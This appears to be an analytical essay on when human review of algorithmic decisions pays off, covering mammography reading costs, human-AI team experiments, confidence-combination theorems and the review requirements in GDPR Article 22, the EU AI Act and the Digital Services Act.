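The second reader adds less than the first. Suppose one radiologist would catch 80% of the cancers that two catch, and each accounts for half of the false recalls. The first reader then finds one cancer in every 7,250 examinations, and the second finds one more in every 29,000. Each reader costs $4.15 per examination, $3 for the reading and $1.15 for false recalls, so the first is worth having if a missed cancer costs more than about $30,000, and the second only if it costs more than about $120,000. At $50,000, two readers together barely break even. Since the second accounts for half of the cost but only a fifth of the benefit, the programme should drop the second reader and keep the first.

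### How much depends on the catch rate

The table shows the cut-off cost in money, which is the most a programme should pay for a reading when two radiologists read every image tagged as normal. False recalls stay at 67 per 5,800 examinations throughout.

| Catch rate | Cost of catching one cancer, at $3 a reading | Cut-off per reading if L is $50,000 | Cut-off per reading if L is $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
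| 1 in 2,000 | $16,600 | $11.35 | $48.85 |
| 1 in 4,300 | $35,700 | $4.66 | $22.11 |
| 1 in 5,800 | $48,100 | $3.16 | $16.09 |
| 1 in 7,700 | $63,900 | $2.10 | $11.84 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $166,000 | $0.10 | $3.85 |

If a missed cancer costs $200,000, a $3 reading is worthwhile in every row. If it costs $50,000, the decision depends on a difference that PRAIM can barely measure. With only 45 cancers, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 7,900.

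The catch rate also differed between the study's two groups. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the viewer, so neither saw the "normal" tag, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged images, or 1 in 4,300. In the AI group, where at least one of them used the viewer, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1 in 7,700. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance, and the groups may have contained different patients. But it is what we would expect if radiologists read less carefully after seeing the tag, and they spent 16 seconds or less on half of the tagged images.

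If the tag does make people careless, readers catch fewer cancers for the same pay. At $50,000 per missed cancer, two readers are then worth their cost only if they don't see the tag. Before a programme drops its readers for catching too few cancers, it should check how many they find when the tag is hidden.

The programme could also tag fewer images as normal, say the least suspicious 30% instead of 57%. Most of the 45 missed cancers probably had scores near the threshold, so radiologists would see many of them, and the catch rate among the images still tagged would fall. The algorithm could then clear those images without a radiologist at a higher L. Publishing the scores of the 45 cancers would let programmes calculate where to set the threshold.

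If radiologists are scarce, what else they could do with their time can matter more than any of these values. At 39 seconds each, the 11,600 readings needed to catch one cancer take about 126 hours. In the same time, two radiologists per image could read the mammograms of about 4,500 more women, and would find about 28 cancers if those women had cancer as often as the women in PRAIM. European programmes are starting to invite women in their forties and early seventies. Where a shortage of radiologists limits this expansion, re-reading images that the software classifies as normal catches far fewer cancers than screening these women would.

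## Why a human reviewer can lower accuracy even when free

Even if radiologists read every mammogram for free, their readings could make a screening programme less accurate. When a radiologist and the algorithm disagree, a person or a rule has to pick an answer, and a team that picks badly makes more mistakes than the algorithm alone. The programme could avoid this by ignoring readings that don't help, but someone would have to know which ones those are.

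A person with the final say can correct the algorithm's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. The team is more accurate than the algorithm alone only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build a general theory of complementarity from this comparison and the reverse one, in which the algorithm corrects the person.

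The more accurate the algorithm is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of the algorithm's correct answers. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time, the reviewer has to fix about 5% of its mistakes to make up for this. If it is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has to fix 38% of them. Campagner and colleagues conclude from seven clinical case studies that people may also correct an algorithm less when it is much stronger than they are, which they call a "dominance trap".

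### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different units, the paper used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

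People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. These comparisons don't include the cost of asking a person.

| Results included | Team compared with the better of human and AI (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
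| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Participants in a decision task choose from a fixed set of options, while those in a creation task produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so their positive average could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

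Comparing the team with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher is slightly unfair to the team. When the two are about equally good, the higher score in the experiment is partly luck, so the team has to beat an inflated score.

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review describes, show why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, so an advised human beats the algorithm alone at any query cost below 0.17. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%. That is still below the AI alone, so consulting them would lower accuracy even if they worked for free.

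A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so when a person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. To match the AI's accuracy, participants would have had to pick the right side in 69% of the disagreements. Their score implies that they picked it about 60% of the time, which is better than chance but worse than always siding with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

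The shortfall persists with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analysed a mostly new set of experiments. Teams scored 0.53 above people alone but 0.35 below the better of the human and the AI, or 0.20 below when eight outlying experiments are excluded. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI alone, so a company can't use the rest to decide whether to keep the human. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of them probably tested models well behind the best of late 2026.

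### Advising a person is different from routing

In over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These experiments measure how accurate people are with AI advice, but not what a team would gain if a router gave people only the cases they handle better than the AI.

In their review, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. The average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, also notes that few of the review's experiments delegate decisions in a structured way.

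Whether the team beats the algorithm can depend on which cases people decide. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, advised people did worse than the algorithm when they decided every statement, but the team beat it when they decided only the uncertain ones. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the labour also did better relative to their stronger member. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and dividing a task into parts isn't quite the same as routing whole cases.

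The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against having people check every decision of an AI that outperforms them, but they provide little evidence on whether people should handle a selected few.

### Who should choose the cases

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested whether the person or the AI should decide who handles a case. Each participant classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, each with ten possible answers. The AI, an image classifier called GoogLeNet Inception v3, was right 77% of the time, and its average confidence was also 77%.

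Some participants could delegate an image to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was overall but didn't see its answers. To test delegation in the other direction, the researchers had the AI delegate to people every image for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is a rough version of the rule for asking at a query cost of zero, because it uses the same figure for human accuracy on every image.

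| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 71.7% |
| Human, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which may delegate to a human | 87.0% |
| Upper limit: at least one of them is right | 89.9% |

No method of choosing between the two answers could have scored above 89.9%, so the AI's simple rule achieved more than three quarters of the possible gain over the AI alone. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI made it less accurate. A person who is much less accurate than the AI overall can still help with images that are hard for the AI.

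The researchers calculated the 87% afterwards from the answers of people who had classified all 100 images. People who received only the images that were difficult for the AI might tire or lose interest, so a system in actual use could do a little worse.

Letting the AI choose which images people look at is also cheaper. When people do the delegating, the company pays them to look at every image, including those they hand over. When the AI chooses, they look at fewer. Participants earned an average of $4.45 for 100 images, so even paying them to look at every image would be worth it for ten more correct answers per 100, if a correct answer is worth more than about 45 cents.

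The rule also worked with a weaker AI. When the researchers reduced the image resolution, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people alone scored 48%. Passing images to people when the AI's confidence was below 50% raised accuracy to 63%.

### Why people delegated the wrong images

People might delegate badly because they dislike relying on a machine, have no good strategy, or don't know which images they will get wrong. In a second experiment with 453 participants, Fügener and colleagues asked people to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate any image rated below 4. In another group, the computer delegated those images automatically.

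The advised group delegated 34% of the images to the AI, compared with 13% for people without advice, so people were willing to use it. But their accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 74.8% without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Automatic delegation brought accuracy to 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

People were generally more accurate when they felt more certain. Participants who could delegate as they wished were right on 87% of the images they kept and rated 4 for certainty, and on 43% of those they kept and rated 1. But on the 41 hardest images, which fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, average certainty was unrelated to accuracy. People felt about as sure of an image that a fifth of them got right as of one that three fifths got right.

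People lacked what Fügener and colleagues call "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know. One plausible reason is that checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. Someone who doesn't know which features separate two breeds of dog can't tell whether they have looked at the right ones. Participants in the GPT-4o fact-checking experiment were also often wrong about statements they felt certain of.

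### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

A team can also fail when the reviewer and the algorithm both give calibrated probabilities, for example that a post violates a content policy. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether a fixed rule could safely turn the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision.

A theorem shows that essentially the only safe rule is to follow the same party, human or algorithm, every time. The rule may switch only when the other party is completely certain. Any other rule will do worse than the less accurate party on some sets of cases. The theorem doesn't involve query costs, so it holds even when every answer is free.

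In a small example built from their proof, four of 18 posts break a rule. The platform follows the human or the algorithm, whichever gives a probability further from one half, which is a natural way to use confidence.

| Posts | Break a rule? | Algorithm's probability | Reviewer's probability | Decision of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/4 | Keep (wrong) |
| 1 | No | 2/3 | 0 | Keep (right) |
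| 6 | No | 0 | 1/4 | Keep (right) |
| 2 | Yes | 1/4 | 2/3 | Keep (wrong) |
| 1 | No | 0 | 2/3 | Keep (right) |
| 6 | No | 1/4 | 0 | Keep (right) |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the reviewer gives eight posts a 1/4 probability of breaking a rule, and two of them do. The algorithm and the reviewer would each get 15 of the 18 posts right alone. Following the more confident party gets only 14 right, because it keeps all four posts that break a rule. Averaging the two probabilities gives those four posts 11/24, just under one half, so it makes the same four mistakes.

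Whenever one party gives a probability of 2/3 and the other gives 1/4, the post breaks a rule. This can't be inferred from either probability alone, but a platform could learn it from past records of both probabilities and the outcomes, and then get all 18 posts right. Wilder and colleagues trained their system on such records.

Without such records, the platform could follow the algorithm except when the reviewer is completely certain. That rule gets 16 posts right, because the reviewer's zero corrects the algorithm's mistake in the second row. Overriding the algorithm when the reviewer is only 95% sure isn't safe, because the cases where the two disagree may be the ones where the reviewer is wrong.

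Combining answers can also work if the parties make mistakes independently, as in the classic argument that a majority of jurors is more reliable than a single juror. A company can't assume independence when a person and an algorithm read the same post. In the image experiment, at least one party was right on 89.9% of the images, compared with about 93.5% if their mistakes had been independent.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often a simple rule fails in practice. It also covers only decisions with two possible answers, whereas the image task had ten. The AI's delegation rule did very well on that task, but it could fail on images that are even harder for people than for the AI.

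The formula in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) for the best accuracy a team can reach can't be right. If two parties answer yes-or-no questions by flipping separate coins, the formula gives 75%, but no way of combining their answers can beat 50%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor reads a blood test and suspects an infection. An algorithm given the same test also reports an infection, and the doctor becomes more confident, although the algorithm has added almost no new information. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Radiologists seem to have made it with CheXpert's predictions, which were based on the same X-rays they were reading.

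*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models the effects of the mistake. In the model, a person and an algorithm estimate a quantity, such as the severity of a disease, from many small pieces of evidence. Each averages the pieces it has, and more pieces give it a higher *precision*, written τ_H for the human and τ_A for the algorithm. The precision of what everyone knows beforehand is τ_0. Information overlap, λ, is the share of the algorithm's evidence that the human already has.

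The average squared errors are

human alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_H)

algorithm alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_A)

human with advice: 1/S + 2λτ_A/S², where S = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The advised human's error would be 1/S if none of the evidence overlapped. The other term is the error added by overlap, including the error from double-counting.

Suppose τ_0 and τ_H are both 1, so the human's error without advice is 0.5. Advice from a weak algorithm, with a precision of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.85, raises that error to 0.536. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would instead lower it slightly, to 0.496. The advice contains some new information, but double-counting the overlap adds more error than the new information removes.

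As the algorithm improves, the best arrangement changes in one of three ways, depending on the overlap. The table gives an example of each, with the human's precision still at 1.

| Information overlap | Human alone is best | Human with advice is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | τ_A below 1.55 | τ_A above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | τ_A below 0.68 | τ_A from 0.68 to 1.10 | τ_A above 1.10 |
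| 0.85 | τ_A below 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, most of the algorithm's evidence is new to the person, so even a weak algorithm helps. At an overlap of 0.67, a hospital should withhold a weak algorithm from its doctors, introduce it once it has improved, and later let it decide alone. At 0.85, the algorithm's advice never helps, and the hospital should switch directly from the doctor to the algorithm when the algorithm becomes more precise.

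These thresholds assume that asking the person costs nothing. A query cost of 0.05, in the same units as the squared error, would lower the threshold for switching to the algorithm from 1.55 to about 1.10 when the overlap is 0.45.

According to the paper, automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never make the result worse, however good the algorithm was, but might improve it too little to justify the query cost. At an overlap of 0.45 and an algorithm precision of 2, using both sources perfectly reduces the squared error by less than 0.002 compared with the algorithm alone, so even a very small query cost would outweigh the gain.

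The prediction also holds only if the algorithm keeps finding new evidence. If doctors learn things from patients that no algorithm can access, the algorithm's precision may level off before it reaches the switching point. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) gave people information that the AI lacked. The AI estimated house prices from tables of data, and people saw its estimates along with a photograph of each house. People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

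### Whether people learn to use the algorithm

Most experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback.

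Feedback seemed to matter when the AI explained its answers. Teams with explanations and feedback scored 0.30 above the better of the human and the AI, though the interval includes zero. Teams with explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 below. This fits the idea that feedback can teach people when to trust an explanation. But Berger and colleagues found no experiment in the 74 papers that varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

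In a later delegation experiment, Fügener and colleagues showed one group their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each image. This group delegated 12.4% of the images and scored 54.4%, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for people without feedback, so there was no sign that feedback helped. But these participants saw no explanations, and an hour with 100 assorted photographs may be too short to learn much.

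Longer experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The raters in the DeepMind study became much better at checking sentences on their own, but on the sentences the AI was least certain about, they still did worse when they could see its verdict.

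## Laws that require human review whatever it costs

Three EU laws limit how far an organisation can rely on an algorithm alone. Because of them, a lender may have to keep its loan officers even if they cost more than they add or make its decisions less accurate. Some of the rules require a person in every case. Others apply only when someone asks for a review, which is usually much cheaper.

### Credit scores and Article 22

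The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

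The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22 of the GDPR bans fully automated significant decisions in principle, and that the ban applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may automate the whole decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In all three cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under these exceptions, Article 22 therefore requires human involvement only on request.

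SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, but the company declined to give details and said that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU's Court of Justice concluded that calculating such a score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

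The ruling rests on a factual finding about how strongly banks rely on the score, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If loan officers often had good reasons to lend to people with poor scores, the score would probably no longer count as the decision. Adding an employee who approves whatever the score implies should make no difference. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Ben Green, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, 2021).

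The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records. A fully automated decision based on such data requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A breast screening programme that lets software clear mammograms without a radiologist may therefore need one or the other, however accurate the software is.

### The AI Act: people who can step in

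The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

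Article 14 doesn't generally say how many cases human overseers must look at. The oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, so one person might monitor thousands of automated decisions and examine only those that look wrong. But a lender refusing a loan would still have to comply with the GDPR.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those areas probably include most uses of the technology. Even with a waiver, the police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because software has identified them in recorded footage.

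None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

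### Complaints about moderation

The Digital Services Act lets an online platform's software make the first decision on a post, and the user can then complain. *Content moderation*, a compliance guide, lists the decisions that users can challenge, including those to remove a post, suspend an account or reject a user's report about someone else's post.

Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. So Meta can replace the moderators who make first decisions, but it must keep qualified people for complaints from the EU. The article does not specify how closely they must review each complaint. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

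### Reviewing every refusal, or only on request

The table translates these rules into the number of times an organisation has to consult a person.

| Rule | Cases that need a person | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, no exception applies | Every significant decision | One per decision |
| GDPR, Article 22, an exception applies | Decisions that the affected person challenges | One per request |
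| AI Act, Article 14, most high-risk systems | None specified, but people must be able to step in | No fixed number |
| AI Act, Article 14, remote biometric identification | Every match that someone acts on, unless a law waives the check | Two per match |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Decisions that users complain about | Staff must supervise, but no fixed number |

If the law requires human review in every case, there is no routing decision to make. If it instead gives people the right to request review, they decide which cases go to a reviewer. They may know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a debt on their file belongs to someone else. But they can't compare the algorithm's accuracy with the reviewer's, and they have no reason to consider what the review costs the lender.

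Suppose a lender's algorithm refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. A correct decision is worth $500 to the lender and the applicant together, and a review costs $25, so c is 0.05. The reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals, but also 2% of the right ones. If applicants can request a review, 30% of those wrongly refused and 10% of those rightly refused do so. For comparison, the table includes a router that picks the 120 refusals on which the algorithm is least confident, 50 of which are wrong.

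| Arrangement | Reviews | Correct decisions added | Query costs | Net gain over the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refusal | 1,000 | 42 | 50 | −8 |
| Review on request | 120 | 16.2 | 6 | 10.2 |
| Router chooses | 120 | 28.6 | 6 | 22.6 |

Reviewing all 1,000 refusals is the most accurate option, but it loses the equivalent of $4,000, while reviewing only on request gains about $5,100. The gap widens as the algorithm improves. If only 50 of the refusals were wrong, reviewing all 1,000 would still cost 50 units but add only 11 correct decisions.

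Review on request saves more money than it costs here because a quarter of the people who ask were wrongly refused. With this reviewer, that share must be at least 11% for the reviews to cover their cost. If only 5% of wrongly refused applicants asked, and the other refused applicants asked as often as before, the share would fall to about 5% and the reviews would lose money.

The total can also hide who benefits. Suppose half of the 100 wrong refusals affect recent immigrants, whose credit histories are short. Only 10% of these immigrants ask for a review, perhaps because they don't know they can, while 50% of the other wrongly refused applicants ask for one. The number of requests stays the same, but the reviewer corrects three of the 50 mistakes affecting immigrants and 15 of the 50 affecting everyone else. As in content moderation, appeals are a poor guide to the algorithm's mistakes,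 because immigrants account for half of the wrong refusals but only one in six of those that reach the reviewer.

Green objects that a right to request review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. The lender's accounts don't include this cost. If each request takes two hours and an applicant's time is worth $15 an hour, the 120 applicants spend $3,600 worth of time, more than the $3,000 the lender spends on reviews.

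### What a person offers besides accuracy

Besides correcting mistakes, human review lets people explain their circumstances, which is another reason to require it. A credit score is based on the assumption that an applicant will behave as people with similar characteristics did. An applicant who missed three payments while in hospital can explain this to a loan officer, who can then consider whether it is likely to happen again, whereas the algorithm may have no field for such an explanation.

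Part of this benefit is accuracy, because the reviewer learns something the algorithm doesn't know. But the applicant may also care about having someone listen, even if the answer stays the same. Green cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and found it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them. Green also cites the philosophical argument that treating someone justly as an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context.

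A named reviewer can also be made to give reasons for a decision and answer for them. If nobody at the lender considered the application, the lender can say only that its algorithm is usually right, not why it was right to refuse this applicant. A court could still hold the lender liable, so responsibility doesn't strictly require a reviewer.

In the example, moving from review on request to review of every refusal adds 880 reviews and loses $9,100, or about $10 per extra review. If each applicant values human consideration at more than that, requiring review of every refusal is the better rule. The 880 extra applicants didn't ask for a review, which suggests that some of them value it less, but others may not have known they could ask.

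Someone who regards a hearing as a right would reject this calculation, just as few people would abolish criminal trials for defendants who are almost certainly guilty. They would say the law should guarantee the hearing, and cost should affect only how the organisation provides it. This is a good argument for letting every applicant speak to a person if they want to, but a weaker one for having a person glance at every file, because an applicant who never speaks to the reviewer has not had a hearing.

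### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, all three approaches assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

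Some of that evidence comes from policing and the courts. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges overrule algorithms more readily, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. In several studies, they also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

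The usual remedies don't work well either. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and people who can see how a model works may be worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but doesn't eliminate it. Green mentions a more encouraging case, in which staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare agency overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This evidence predates today's language models, but many later experiments also found that human involvement can lower accuracy.

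Green's second objection is that requiring oversight can make a bad system acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes. Green argues that the court should have examined the quality of the score instead of relying on judges to correct it.

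Oversight can also shift blame onto the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green says the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than those who followed it. This weakens the accountability argument for human review, since a named reviewer can shield the people who made the more important decision.

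Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, whether the decision needs human discretion, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. If a trustworthy algorithm makes decisions that need little discretion, Green would let it decide mainly or entirely alone. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to show through experiments that they can do it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would also keep monitoring them afterwards.

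The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

### Better reviews of fewer cases

Green's evidence against human review is strongest when reviewers see much the same information as the algorithm and must judge whether the algorithm is right. A person who contests a decision often brings new information, which makes the reviewer's task easier. Green expects reviews of contested decisions to go badly too, but bases this on studies of people overriding algorithms, not on studies of appeals.

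Organisations can also make reviews better. Green mentions several promising methods, such as having reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, or requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. These methods take time, which raises c. Suppose they double the cost of a review to $50, but the reviewer now reverses 90% of wrong refusals and only 1% of right ones. With review on request, the lender's net gain rises from 10.2 to 14.1. If the lender has to review every refusal, its loss grows from 8 to 19. Spending more on each review therefore makes most sense when people review few cases.

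A law that demands a review of every case pushes lenders the other way. It fixes the number of reviews but not the time each one takes, so the cheapest way to comply is to spend a few seconds on each. Some guidance tries to prevent this by treating a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. But the rate of agreement is a poor measure of how well someone reviews. A perfect reviewer would reverse the 100 wrong refusals in the example and agree with the other 900. A reviewer who reversed 100 refusals at random would agree with the algorithm just as often, but would correct only about ten mistakes and introduce about 90.

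The SCHUFA judgment addresses part of Green's criticism. Green argued in 2021 that bans on "solely" automated decisions do little, because a person usually makes the final decision, at least formally. In 2023, the court looked at how much the bank actually relied on the score. Its ruling also gave people the right to meaningful information about the logic behind such scores, which can help them find mistakes that a reviewer would have missed.

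Institutional oversight is mostly a fixed cost, so it adds little to the cost of each decision when a system makes many. But even a well-tested system will sometimes wrongly refuse someone, who then needs a person to complain to. Governments could require both an evaluation of the system and a right to request review.

### Legally required review in practice

There is little direct evidence on how well legally required review works. Nobody can yet measure the effects of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies preparing for the Act often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a survey finding. Still, a chart doesn't show whether the person named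 on it has the time or skill to find mistakes.

Regulators will have trouble checking this as well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how the Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it. Awareness is a modest goal, given Green's evidence that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

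A more direct test would be to put cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' queue and count how many they correct. If a reviewer catches about 60% of mistakes, 50 such cases would measure that rate to within about 14 percentage points. At $25 a review, the test would cost $1,250.
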